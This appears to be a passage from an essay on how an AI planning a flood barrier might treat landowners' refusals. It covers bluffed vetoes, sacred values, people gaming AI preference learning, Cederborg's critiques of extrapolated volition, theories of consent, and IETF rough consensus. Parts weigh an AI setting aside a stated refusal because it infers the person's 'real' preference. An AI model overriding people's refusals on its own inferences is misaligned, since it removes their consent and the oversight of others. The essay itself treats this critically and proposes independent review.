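If the AI can learn so little from what people say, it might look at what they do. It could test an objector by offering more money. If Lena said that no sum could make up for losing her view and then took $150,000, she may have been lying, but taking the money wouldn't prove it.

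But accepting money doesn't show that the earlier objection was feigned. Ruth would accept $300,000 and Omar would accept $150,000, although both really preferred the status quo to $100,000. The AI learns only that the new offer is high enough to be accepted. An owner in debt might even accept a payment she will regret.

A refusal is just as hard to interpret, because it may mean that the offer is too low, that the owner expects a better one, or that she doesn't think the thing should be for sale. Psychologists use the term "sacred values" for things, such as a holy site or a family grave, that people refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods. For people with such values, a larger offer can make agreement less likely.

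The best-known example comes from a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a site for nuclear waste. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, found that about 51% of residents were willing to accept the site without payment. When the survey added a yearly payment to every resident, only about 25% were willing. The offer seems to have weakened residents' sense that accepting the site was a civic duty. An AI that had used payment to test the residents' objections would have created many new, sincere ones.

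In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues found a similar reaction among Israeli settlers and Palestinians. Those who regarded an issue such as land as sacred became more hostile to a compromise when it came with material benefits, but less hostile when the other side made a painful symbolic concession of its own. An owner with a family graveyard might likewise reject any sum of money but agree if the town moved the graves with a proper ceremony and admitted what it was asking of him, and his agreement wouldn't show that he had been bluffing.

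People also call things sacred when they would trade them. Negotiation researchers call such values "pseudo-sacred". *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel et al., 2009) found that treating an issue as sacred led to more deadlock when negotiators had good alternatives to a deal, but made little difference when their alternatives were poor. Owners with a veto have a good alternative because they can always keep the status quo, so the AI should expect many claims of principle from owners who are comfortable with it. Some would be tactics, but others would come from people who sincerely believed that they would never sell and had never faced a strong reason to. A man who gives up the family graveyard to pay for his daughter's operation has not shown that he was lying about what it meant to him.

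A better test would make people lose money by feigning an objection. An objector would have to give up any chance of a better offer, as the Pennsylvania farmer did when he sold his development rights. The AI could let each objector choose between $100,000 now and a binding promise that it will never build on their land or pay them for it.

| Owner | Result of taking $100,000 | Result of taking the promise | Choice |
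|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | loses $200,000 | no change | the promise |
| Omar | loses $20,000 | no change | the promise |
| Lena | gains $120,000 | no change | $100,000 |

This test separates Lena from the other two without anyone having to judge her honesty. It works for the same reason as a single final vote and has the same drawback, because the AI has to keep its promise to Ruth and Omar and the town loses the barrier. The test can't distinguish Omar, who overstated his loss by $180,000, from Ruth, who told the truth. It also wouldn't expose a spoiler who wanted the neighbours to flood, since that person would gladly accept the promise.

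## Inferring people's values instead of asking for them

Lena can feign an objection only because the AI acts on what she says. If it worked from a model of what each owner wants, the model would put her true cost at –$20,000 even if she said "no". It would also put Omar's at $120,000, although the AI couldn't tell him apart from Ruth by offering a binding promise. The AI could then offer each owner slightly more than their true cost, and the theorems about private values would no longer apply.

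Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition takes this idea furthest. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. If Fred wants a diamond but asks for the wrong box, the AI would give him the box with the diamond.

### What the AI would have to know

Better information would correct Fred's request but not Lena's feigned objection, because she isn't wrong about anything. If she knew everything the AI knows, including how much the town can afford, she would hold out more skilfully. An AI that simulated how a wiser Lena would vote could therefore get another false "no". It has to use the simulation to estimate how much she would like each outcome, and ignore how she would vote to bring one about.

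Even then, the model would show that Lena would rather have $300,000 than $100,000. She sincerely wants more money, and only her claim to prefer the status quo is false. The AI would know it could build the barrier without harming her, but it would still need a rule for sharing the gain.

The AI also needs to know amounts. Knowing that Ruth loves her orchard is not enough, because she loses from the barrier at $250,000 and gains at $350,000. Some people may have no single amount. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. You could help this person by offering all three at once, by working out which they would enjoy most, or by asking what they would want after learning that their preferences are circular. These methods may give different answers. If Ruth's price for the orchard depended on how someone asked her,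 the AI would have to choose a method before it could state her true cost.

Predicting what people would enjoy isn't enough either. In Arbital's example, it is unhelpful to give vegetarians pepperoni just because it would taste best to them. An AI would make the same mistake if it moved a family graveyard because it predicted that the owner would be happier with the money.

According to Arbital, all this is far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a very capable AI, partly because phrases such as "know more" themselves involve value judgements. A less capable AI would have to infer people's values from what they do, and people can mislead with their actions as well as their words.

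### Misleading an AI that watches

If Lena refuses $100,000, an AI that assumes people always act on their preferences will conclude that her cost is high. It could look at the rest of her behaviour instead, but she can change that too if she knows the AI is watching.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem. In an ordinary assistance game, an AI helps one person and learns about their goals by watching what they do. The person has no reason to mislead it, because both want the same result. In the version with several people, each person first does some work while the AI watches. The AI then estimates what they all want and acts to maximise their total reward. Each person would prefer the AI to favour their own goals, so each may gain by acting as if their goals were different.

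Suppose two owners show the AI how much of a shared meadow to mow, and it copies the average of what they do. One mows 20% of it. The other would like the AI to mow 50%. If she mows 50% herself, the AI will mow 35%. If she mows

2 × 50% − 20% = 80%

the AI will mow exactly the 50% she wants. Fickinger and colleagues found that a widely used family of learning methods has this weakness, because these methods match the AI's behaviour to the average of what people demonstrate. They also wrote an algorithm that quickly finds the most profitable misleading behaviour, so the difficulty of the calculation would not protect the AI.

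Better learning methods can't remove the problem entirely. Gibbard's theorem applies to any procedure that turns people's actions into one outcome, even if those actions aren't called votes. So somebody has a reason to mislead the AI unless it considers only two options or lets one person, perhaps picked by lot, choose.

### When honest work is worth more than a lie

The theorem assumes that people care only about the final outcome. But someone who works for themselves while the AI watches also cares about the results of that work. Fickinger and colleagues give each person the goal of maximizing

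*β* × (reward from their own work) + (reward from what the AI does)

where *β* is the weight of their own work. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, everybody can safely be honest whenever *β* is greater than *M*. If rewards can take any value, the condition is

*β* > *M*/*γ*

where *γ* is the smallest amount that anyone loses by doing something other than what is best for them.

Suppose the AI will plant one kind of fruit tree on town land and watches what the owners plant at home. Each owner's favorite kind is worth at most $10,000 a year to her, and every other kind is worth at least $2,000 less. The condition is then *β* > 5. If an owner's own harvest counts six times as much as her interest in the town's trees, planting any other kind at home costs her at least $12,000. She could gain at most $10,000 by misleading the AI, so she plants her favorite.

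The AI can raise *β* by letting people work for themselves longer before it acts. But this delays the benefit of having an AI that acts for everyone, as Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in an earlier paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues give a real-world example. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. The pranksters lost nothing by typing things they would not otherwise have said. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where an offensive message has consequences for the sender.

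The condition is hard to meet when someone is nearly indifferent between two options, because *γ* is then close to zero and *β* has to be very large. A smaller *β* still helps. In a vote with three people and three options, a third of all possible preferences sometimes let people gain by misleading the AI when they only announced a choice. That share fell to a ninth when they also had to live with their choice and it mattered as much to them as the AI's decision.

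The barrier is a much worse case. If the AI covered each owner's estimated true cost and shared the remaining gain equally, Lena would get $98,000. If she convinced the AI that her cost was $300,000, she would get $386,000. She might do so by spending $15,000 on fruit trees she doesn't want and tending them carefully for three summers. The pretence would gain her $288,000, about 19 times what she spent on it. Learning from behaviour is therefore safest for routine decisions whose effects are small compared with people's daily lives, and least safe for rare, large ones.

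How people behaved before anyone had heard of the barrier is better evidence. If Lena bought a pump after the last flood and complained to the council about the river, she wasn't trying to influence an AI. But this works properly only for the first project, because afterwards everybody knows that their ordinary behaviour may affect a later payment.

Honest behaviour also tells the AI too little. It reveals what people like best, but not how much they care or what compromise they would accept. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with two people and three options:

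| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The AI would see one person choose A and the other choose C, but would never see anyone choose B, although B is best for the two together. Similarly, Ruth's careful pruning shows that she wants to keep the orchard, but not whether $200,000 or $300,000 would make up for losing it.

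As a remedy, Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the AI reward each person only for choices they haven't made before, so that people go on to reveal their second and third choices. The AI then learns how each person ranks the options, but still not how strong their preferences are. In the worst case, the best option is better than the AI's choice by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

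Wojtowicz and colleagues later found that people can gain by exaggerating when they compare a chatbot's answers. This is a version of the same problem, since those people usually lose nothing by choosing an answer they don't like.

### Acquiring a real objection

Even if the AI could read minds, people could still gain leverage by changing what they want. Lena's contract to forfeit $400,000 if she accepted a low price was one example, but the AI could see when and why she signed it. A change in her character would be harder to discount. If she spends three summers among the fruit trees hoping to fool the AI, she may come to love them. Her true cost might then be $300,000, and an AI that read her mind perfectly would find her objection to $100,000 sincere.

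She may not gain from this. Under the rule that shares the gain equally, the result depends on whose values we use to judge it.

| | Payment | Gain by her old values | Gain by her new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena stays as she is | $98,000 | $118,000 | – |
| Lena comes to love the trees | $386,000 | $406,000 | $86,000 |

Lena would have called this a triumph before she grew to love the trees, but now losing them leaves her worse off than if she had never planted them. A liar gets the extra money without the loss, so deliberately acquiring an attachment is a poor substitute for lying. It makes more sense for someone who expects the attachment to fade once the money arrives, or who can arrange for somebody else to form the attachment.

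Appointing a delegate is one way to do that. Lena could sell her land for a token sum to a trust whose director believes that nobody should build on riverbanks, under an agreement that she receives most of any payment. If the AI models the director, it finds a sincere objection, so Lena doesn't have to love the trees or lie about them. Giving control of the land to an AI that she had trained to value it very highly would also work, if the town gave that AI a say. The town's AI could defend itself by considering the person who benefits instead of the delegate. That is easy when there is a written agreement, but harder when an owner just leaves the decision to a cousin she knows is stubborn.

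The leverage people gain by objecting can also make sincere objections more common. If groups with uncompromising views get larger concessions, they have more to offer their members and may grow. Members may also raise children who sincerely hold the same views. The AI would then have helped create objections that it could never expose as strategic, because they would be sincere.

How strongly an AI rewards such views depends partly on how it combines people's values. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, considers an AI that adds up everyone's preferences after rescaling each person's to have the same variance (a measure of spread). This method gives enormous power to anyone who wants exactly one thing and considers everything else equally worthless, even though it seems fair.

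A rough calculation shows why. Suppose there are *n* options, and an ordinary person finds half of them good and half bad. After rescaling, the gap between good and bad is 2 for that person. For the single-minded person, the gap between the one acceptable option and the rest is about √*n*. With a million options, that gap is 1,000, so this person outvotes almost 500 ordinary people who all want something else. With about 3 × 10²⁰ options, which is not many for an AI that could rearrange the world in countless ways, one such person outvotes everyone else alive. People would therefore benefit under such a rule from becoming as inflexible as they could.

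The AI might refuse to count preferences that people acquired after it announced a project. That would stop Lena's scheme, but it would also ignore a neighbour who had a child that year and now needs the garden. A subtler test is to extrapolate what people would want if they understood themselves better. Arbital gives the example of a man who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes that this comes from the goodness of his heart. If he could see his emotions written out, he would find mostly bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. Similarly, someone who discovered that she had grown attached to her trees to get paid might lose some of the attachment. But she might also decide that she loves them anyway, as people often do with things they began for bad reasons.

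### People who truly want others harmed

Yudkowsky once adopted a procedure for settling disagreements that would have given spoilers extraordinary power, although it assumed perfect knowledge of everyone's values.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the procedure for a person who can't decide between moral theories. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates. The delegates bargain as though a lottery will settle the final vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but the parliament doesn't use a lottery. In the version for extrapolated volition, every human being has a delegate, and the delegates decide what the AI does.

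The imaginary lottery protects minorities by giving the majority a reason to compromise, as a lottery does in Heitzig and Simmons's voting methods. Without it, as Cederborg points out, a 51% majority who agreed about everything could have the AI torment the other 49%, even if the majority only mildly liked the idea.

But a minority may want something terrible. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a few fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. The bargaining goes as follows:

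1. The fanatics' delegates intend to vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise, because they believe that even a few votes give it some chance of happening.
2. The heretics' delegates believe the same, and would do almost anything to remove that chance.
3. The fanatics would give up their small chance of the worst punishment for a high chance of a milder one.
4. The heretics' delegates therefore vote for the milder punishment, and nearly everybody in the parliament has now agreed to it.

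The milder punishment can still be horrific, as long as a very capable AI could think of something far worse. Nobody in this story lies or bluffs, so an AI that checked whether the fanatics were sincere would find that they were.

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in the 2023 note on Arbital, with a simple calculation. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that for the other 99% hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0, the lottery is worth

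0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

to the other 99%. That is slightly worse than nothing, so they would rather surrender the entire future to the 1% than face the lottery. Yudkowsky concluded that the parliament must not start from such a lottery. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to put extrapolated volition into practice.

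The spoilers' power depends on their number and on how much harm they want. If hell is *H* times as bad as the good future is good, a group can demand everything once its share of the population exceeds 1/(1 + *H*). The table shows what 1% of the population could get the others to accept, and compares the lottery with a veto that preserves the status quo. The status quo also counts as 0.

| If the talks fail | Value to the other 99% | Worst deal they would accept |
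|---|---|---|
| Lottery, hell 10 times as bad | 0.89 | giving up 11% of the good future |
| Lottery, hell 100 times as bad | –0.01 | giving up all of it |
| Lottery, hell 1,000 times as bad | –9.01 | a future nine times as bad as the good one is good |
| Status quo continues | 0 | giving up all of it |

A status-quo veto still gives spoilers a lot of leverage. Like any holdout, they can block a good future or demand nearly all the gain for allowing it. But they can't make the others accept anything worse than the status quo, because the others have vetoes too. For example, a spoiler on the riverbank could block the barrier and leave his neighbours to flood as before, but he couldn't make them agree to a second flood every year by threatening them with a third.

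Inferring people's values helps against those who only pretend to be spoilers, since their inferred values would not include a wish for anyone to suffer. It does nothing against sincere spoilers, and under the lottery it may make things worse. Cederborg observes that people get more influence the more harm they want to inflict. People who understood this would have a reason to become crueller, or to choose the cruellest delegate they could find.

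Cederborg instead proposes that the AI count one person's preference about another only if the preference expresses concern for that other person's well-being, or if that person would approve of the AI counting it. The fanatics would then have no punishment to threaten, but the AI would ignore something they sincerely want.

### Could the AI find any action that harms nobody?

Another way to stop spoilers is to keep the lottery but let the delegates choose only among actions that leave nobody worse off and at least one person better off, which economists call Pareto improvements. This would rule out hurting heretics, because it leaves them worse off. Cederborg argues that the proposal fails because, for a large group of humans, every conceivable action by a powerful AI makes things worse for someone, so the AI could never act.

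Two zealots could be enough to cause this if each thinks that any improvement in a heretic's life makes the world worse. Suppose they disagree about who is a heretic, but everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Then at least one of them will sincerely object to anything the AI does to help anyone.

In the online discussion, one reader replied that fanatics might accept a trade. Suppose nine heretics and one fanatic can share 20 extra cakes, and the fanatic dislikes each cake that a heretic gets as much as he enjoys one of his own. If the AI gives him 11 cakes and each heretic one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains one. The division is unfair, but everybody is better off. Fanatics and heretics already trade in ordinary life, so many of them must be willing to make a deal if they get enough in return.

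Cederborg answered that a single person whom no offer could win over is enough to prevent agreement. Such a person might believe that an AI with the power to punish heretics has a duty to do so, and that no reward could make up for letting an unethical AI decide the fate of the world. If even one heretic also refuses to be punished, no action satisfies both.

Several people hoped that extrapolation would help, because someone who knew more and had thought longer might stop wanting heretics punished. That may be true of most fanatics, but it would have to be true of all of them. Cederborg doubted that it would be, because the wish to punish heretics rests on simple and common moral feelings, such as the belief that someone who could stop a wrongdoer and doesn't is also to blame. Nobody has extrapolated a human being, so neither side has evidence from an actual case.

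A more technical reply concerned the status quo. The zealot objects to the AI existing at all, so he objects even if it only bakes a cake. The reader suggested comparing each action with what would happen if the AI, already built, did nothing. The AI's existence would then be part of the status quo, and nobody could object to an action on that ground. Doing nothing would always be allowed, because it can't be worse than itself. Cederborg replied that a slightly different zealot might not mind an AI that never acts, but would object to one that acts and leaves heretics unpunished, so the AI would only be allowed to do nothing.

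People who bear no malice can also make incompatible demands. In another of Cederborg's examples, ancient Egyptians built a temple, and later generations took it apart and used the stones for a second temple, which also fell. One believer thinks that anyone with the power to rebuild the first temple from the stones must do so. Another thinks the same about the second. Each would rather lose the stones in an accident than see a powerful AI put them to the wrong use or leave them unused. Neither wishes anybody harm, and most people would happily let either of them have the stones. A very capable AI could think of a vast number of actions and still find none that both believers accept, because each insists on a use of the stones that the other forbids.

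These examples show that two people could paralyse the AI, but not that such people exist, so they don't fully support the claim about every conceivable action. The claim is still a reasonable guess for actions that affect the whole world. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving any given person worse off by their own standards. If these chances are independent, the probability that it harms none of eight billion people is about 1 in 3,000. At the same odds, the chance that any of the ten owners of the barrier's land would object is negligible. The argument is therefore a much bigger problem for an AI that needs the consent of all humanity than for one that needs the consent of the people whose land it wants to use.

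Inference also has a drawback. When people have to vote, a stranger on another continent who would mildly dislike the barrier will probably never hear of it, and wouldn't bother to object if he did. An AI that modelled everybody's values and refused to make anyone worse off would detect his objection without being told, so it couldn't build the barrier even if it knew everyone's values perfectly. In Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem, by contrast, large groups fail because people's values are private.

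## Which objections an AI could set aside without overriding anyone

Even if the AI could read every owner's mind and knew exactly who was bluffing, that knowledge alone wouldn't give it the right to ignore a bluff.

### Four refusals

Four owners have turned down $100,000.

- **Lena** wants the barrier and would gain from it even without payment.
- **Omar** would lose $120,000 and claims that he would lose $300,000.
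- **Jonas** has a family graveyard on his land and would refuse any sum.
- **Petra** joined a society that opposes all building on riverbanks, because its members tend to get better offers. She has since come to believe in the cause, and no sum would change her mind now.

If the AI goes ahead, it may override what an owner claims to value, what the owner really values, or both.

| Owner | What the AI does | Overrides the stated value? | Overrides the real value? |
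|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | builds and pays $100,000 | yes | no |
| Omar | builds and pays $100,000 | yes | yes |
| Omar | builds and pays $130,000 | yes | no |
| Jonas | builds and pays any sum | yes | yes |
| Petra | builds and pays any sum | yes | yes, by her present values |

Omar appears twice because he overstates a real objection. If the AI exposes his exaggeration, it learns that he needs less than $300,000, but dismissing his objection altogether would still harm him.

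The AI can avoid overriding either value only if the owner agrees. It can sometimes get that agreement without giving in to a lie, because Omar's answer has two parts. The first, "I would need $300,000," is a claim, and the AI can disbelieve it without wronging him. It can then offer $130,000, which he may accept. The second, "No," is a refusal, which can't be true or false. The difficult cases are those where the AI knows the claim is false and the owner still refuses.

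### Treating the refusal as final

One view is that the refusal stands whatever the AI knows, because consent is an act that nobody else can perform for you. If the AI knew that Lena was about to promise to lend a neighbour her boat, it couldn't make the promise for her. Similarly, it can't give itself permission to build on her land just because it knows she would like the result. The philosopher Tom Dougherty argues in *Yes Means Yes* (2015) that consent must be communicated, so a private wish is not enough.

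An action can also wrong someone without harming them. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who enters your house while you are out, naps in your bed on sheets he brought, and leaves no trace. You lose nothing, but he has still wronged you, because you get to decide who sleeps there.

Medical law gives refusals similar authority. In *Re T* (1992), the English Court of Appeal held that a competent adult may refuse treatment for rational reasons, irrational reasons or no reason at all. Doctors may presume that an unconscious patient would agree to treatment, unless the patient has validly refused it. The court still let doctors give T a blood transfusion she had refused, partly because it found that her mother had pressured her. The judges were therefore willing to ask whether the refusal was her own decision, which is different from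 asking whether it was good for her.

In practice, other people would also find it hard to tell an AI that had correctly judged that Lena didn't mean her "no" from one that simply wanted its barrier, because both would say so. "She said no but meant yes" is a notorious excuse for rape, and it shows the danger of letting whoever wants to go ahead decide what a refusal meant.

The main objection is that a veto also gives Lena power over other people. A patient who refuses a transfusion mainly risks her own life, but an owner who refuses the barrier leaves a neighbourhood to flood. Many governments will not force treatment on a competent patient but will force a landowner to sell. A refusal's authority therefore depends on what entitles the person to a say, and a stranger who merely dislikes the look of the barrier has even less authority than the owner.

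Someone who treats every refusal as final can accept this and still defend Lena's veto. They can argue that Lena shouldn't lie, but that the town's remedy is to refuse to pay her.

### Following what people really prefer

On the opposite view, people have vetoes so that nobody can impose a loss on them, and someone who is bluffing faces no such loss. Lena prefers the barrier to the status quo, so an AI that obeyed her "no" would give her the worse of the two outcomes and leave her neighbours exposed to flooding.

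Lena hasn't consented even if consent is a state of mind, as Heidi Hurd argues in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996). Hurd's account would make words only evidence of consent, so an AI that could see the state of mind directly would not need them. But the state of mind Hurd describes is an intention about what another person does, which is more than a preference between outcomes. Although Lena prefers the barrier, she has no intention of letting the town build it for $100,000.

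Ordinary trade shows why the difference matters. Suppose a baker would rather sell a loaf for $2 than throw it away, but asks for $4. A customer who takes the loaf and leaves $2 makes the baker better off than if nobody had bought it, but has still stolen the loaf. The customer would be no more entitled to it if the baker had lied about the cost of flour.

Lena's true cost is –$20,000. If only her real preference between the barrier and the status quo counted, the AI could build on her land and pay her nothing. It could also pay every other owner barely more than their true cost, and the town would keep almost the entire gain. Dividing the gain equally might be fairer, but it would still be a forced sale at a price the AI chose.

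This objection is weaker when the person has nothing to sell. If the wall didn't touch Lena's land and she had a vote only as a resident, setting aside her bluff would take away only her bargaining power. Whether people are entitled to that power is a question about how the town should share the gain, and the AI can't answer it by knowing what she prefers.

Petra's case is different because the AI has to decide which of her preferences are real. By her old values, $100,000 is a good price. But someone who converts to a religion in order to marry may later become devout, and we would not call her faith fake. If the AI goes by present preferences, it has to treat Petra like Jonas, even though her conviction began as a tactic.

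### Judging reasons instead of motives

A third approach is to ask whether there is a good enough reason for the objection, regardless of who raises it or why. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that no one could reasonably reject. His fuller definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes such principles as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement".

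In *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982), Scanlon explains that "unforced" excludes agreements people accept only because others can hold out longer and insist on better terms, as well as agreements made under threat. His later book, *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), describes talks about water rights in which one landowner controls most of the water and is quick to anger. It might be irrational for the neighbours to demand a guaranteed minimum, since they could provoke him and end up with less. But their demand would be reasonable, and he would be unreasonable to reject it, since his power to hold out for better terms doesn't justify his getting them.

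Lena therefore can't base an objection on her power to block the barrier. She could reasonably reject a principle that gave the town the whole gain, but she would have to make that complaint openly, and it would apply equally to the other owners. Likewise, the town can't justify a low price by pointing out that it can wait longer than an owner in debt.

Under Scanlon's test, the people behind the barrier can reject principles too. He generally compares complaints one person at a time, without adding up small ones. Suppose the $2 million in flood damage falls evenly on 2,000 households, and each would lose $1,000 without the barrier. If the town paid Ruth $100,000, she would lose $200,000, far more than any one household, so she could reasonably reject a principle that allowed this. If the flood was likely to drown somebody, that person's complaint would be stronger than hers.

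However, the test doesn't measure Ruth's complaint by her true cost, because Scanlon considers what people in a given situation generally have reason to want and leaves out individual tastes. In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), he argues that a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god still has a weaker claim to help with the monument than he would have to help with food. Ruth could appeal to the loss of land her family has worked for generations, but if most people in that position would be satisfied with $200,000, the extra $100,000 she needs may not count.

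Jonas has a weaker case if his objection is that the ground is sacred. The philosopher Parfit quotes Scanlon as saying that impersonal values "are not themselves grounds for reasonable rejection". For Scanlon, a reason to reject a principle has to concern what the principle would do to somebody. Jonas could still object that he would lose the place where he mourns his parents, but this is only part of what he believes, and perhaps not the part that matters most to him.

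Jonas has more protection under Gerald Gaus's theory of public justification, in which a rule has authority over people only if each of them has sufficient reason to accept it by their own standards. Those reasons need not be shared, so a religious belief held by only one person can defeat a rule. Each person compares the rule with having no rule on the matter. If the AI proposed a rule that allowed building over graves, Jonas would have reason to prefer no rule, so the rule would have no authority over him.

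Under Gaus's test, an objection counts only if the person has a reason for it, and her saying so isn't enough. Baccarini, in *Having a reason and distributive justice in The order of public reason*, explains that having a reason is different from thinking you have one. The person must be able to reach the reason by respectable reasoning, and there must be no defeating consideration she could easily find. This standard is much more modest than Yudkowsky's extrapolation. Petra's conviction would count if it survived her own honest reflection, including reflection on how she came by it. Lena's bluff gives her no reason to prefer the status quo, and Omar's gives him none once the price is $130,000.

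Gaus (2013), in *On Theorizing about Public Reason*, also argues that moral truth about the rules people live by depends on what a group can endorse. An AI therefore couldn't overrule Jonas by claiming to have discovered the truth about graves. But this protection also brings back much of the problem with vetoes, because one sincere objector can defeat a rule that everyone else needs.

The general objection to judging only reasons is that people can give reasons that aren't their own. *Motive Matters*, an essay on liberalism and insincerity, distinguishes disagreeing *for* good reasons from disagreeing merely *with* good reasons. In its example, a person opposes affirmative action because he dislikes Black people. He can cite respectable arguments, since reasonable people can oppose the policy, but they aren't why he opposes it. Lena's complaint about the shade on her garden is likewise a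 respectable argument that isn't her real reason for objecting.

An AI that knows Lena's mind can accept that the shade is a real loss to her and still find that, by her own standards, drier floors outweigh it. Her true cost of –$20,000 already includes the shade.

Both theories test rules or principles, and neither philosopher proposed letting an official cancel people's vetoes. A rule that gave an AI this power would itself have to be tested. Even people who never bluff could reasonably reject it if the AI might misjudge them or its owners might misuse the AI. Judging objections by their reasons may therefore lead back to treating refusals as final.

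### Groups that already test objections

Some organisations let somebody rule on objections. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, decides by "rough consensus". Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that the IETF doesn't require unanimity because one intransigent person could then stop everything by repeating "No!" A working group must address every objection but need not accommodate it. Its chair can declare rough consensus over an objection if the group has truly considered the problem and concluded that it has an answer or isn't worth fixing.

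The chair begins by asking what people can't live with, since asking whether everyone is happy invites complaints about taste. The number of objectors is not supposed to decide the matter. Resnick gives two examples:

- A hundred people support a protocol, and a few say that it will cause congestion and has no way to back off. If nobody answers them, there is no consensus.
- A small group of experts has considered one member's elegant algorithm and decided that the existing one is safer. The member recruits a hundred colleagues, some from sales and marketing, to post messages of support. When the chair asks for new information, they have none, and the chair may go ahead.

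The chair doesn't have to decide whether the member was sincere, because a feigned objection improves the standard if it points to a real flaw and fails otherwise. Resnick also rejects deals in which two people each agree to drop an objection if the other does, because both flaws then remain. Members who can't trade their objections have much less reason to feign them.

A sincere objector with an unusual reason is well protected here if the reason is technical. The group must deal with the problem even if only one person raises it and that person then loses interest and leaves. But while other engineers can check whether a protocol causes congestion, they couldn't check whether an orchard is worth $300,000 to Ruth, and a chair might classify her attachment as a matter of taste.

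The chair also needs to be trustworthy. Resnick says that objectors are owed a reasoned explanation and can appeal, but a recent dispute shows that this may not help them much. The dispute was over a proposal to let TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, rely on ML-KEM, a method designed to resist quantum computers, without an older method as a backup. Opponents feared that an undiscovered flaw in ML-KEM would then expose the encrypted traffic.

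In *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, Ivezic (2026) reports that in December 2025 the chairs found no consensus to publish, but in July 2026 they declared rough consensus. They put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. One former critic agreed that revisions had resolved his technical objections, but the cryptographer Tanja Lange wrote that the group had addressed none of hers. When a European Commission official asked how the chairs had weighed the responses, a chair answered that they would release no further analysis. Ivezic thinks the decision was defensible but that the chairs owed the public an explanation of how they reached it.

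Appeals mostly examined whether officials had followed the process. In its response to *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IETF's steering group found no process failures and declined to directly address the complaint about the decision to adopt the draft. The Internet Architecture Board denied a later appeal because it did not find that the chairs had exceeded their discretion. Wouters (2026), the responsible official, reproduces in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* the board's clarification that Wouters's first account of the responses "did not accurately describe the record". The board added that a more precise account had followed and that it had not found bad faith. An objector can therefore go through several appeals without anyone new deciding whether the objection was right.

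Many communities that live or campaign together use a different test. In *On Conflict and Consensus*, Butler and Rothstein (1987) say that a person may block a proposal only on the basis of a principle the group has adopted, or because the group's well-being depends on blocking it, and not for personal preference. The group decides whether the concern is legitimate, and the individual then decides whether to block or to "stand aside", which lets the proposal pass with the concern on the record. If the individual rejects a reasonable solution, the group may declare the matter resolved.

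This makes the interested parties the judges. If the households behind the barrier could rule on Ruth's objection, finding it illegitimate would save them from flooding. *Consensus decision making* (Racheli, 2008) describes a milder version used by one housing community, in which a few other members must see a legitimate connection between the objection and a community value but don't have to agree with the objection. That would protect Ruth if some of her neighbours understood what the orchard meant, but it would give less protection to a lone believer whose neighbours couldn't understand his religion.

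The requirement can also favour insincere objectors over sincere ones. Racheli quotes another member who doubts that it prevents idiosyncratic blocks, because most people can justify nearly anything by a higher principle, sincerely or not. Petra chose a principle that would help her bargain, and a society already exists to explain it, whereas Ruth has only her love of her trees. Sociocracy.info's *Decisions and Power* argues that so-called personal preferences are really about values, which nobody can measure as valid or invalid.

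In the online discussion *Consensus, Majority Vote, "Blocks"* (2011), a member of one community reports that a stricter test ended blocks by people who simply didn't like a proposal. In the same discussion, R. Philip Dowds says a sincere objector must either claim to know better than the community what is good for it or give up his convictions to get along.

Groups can discourage casual objections without judging them. *Busting the Myth, or Changing the Terms?* describes the N Street community, where people who block a proposal have to convene meetings to work out an alternative. Those meetings might deter Lena, since she has no problem to solve. Ruth could use them to ask for a different route. But they also give someone who wants better terms a place to bargain, and Jonas would have to sit through them with no alternative to offer.

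### When the AI is the judge

An AI that ruled on objections to its own barrier would have a stake in the ruling, as the households behind the barrier do. A separate judge would be better, but a second copy of the same AI would tend to make the same mistakes. The town could instead use a panel and let the owner appoint a member, as parties often do in arbitration. The panel would need to see the AI's evidence and decide for itself whether the objection was sincere, because checking only that the AI had followed its procedure would repeat the weakness of the IETF appeals.

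Owners could contest some findings more easily than others. If the AI inferred that Lena was bluffing from her purchase of a pump and her letter to the council about the river, she could reply that the pump was for a tenant. If it relied on a model of her mind and no particular observation, she could only repeat that she objected, which the AI would have expected whether or not she was bluffing. A finding she can't rebut shouldn't outweigh her word, especially when even fairly good detectors accuse so many sincere people.

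An explanation also has drawbacks. Future bluffers can learn from it what to hide, and publishing it would reveal private facts about Lena to the whole town. The AI could show the evidence only to her and the panel. It would also have to wait for the panel's decision before building, because a successful appeal wouldn't help Jonas if the diggers had already moved the graves.

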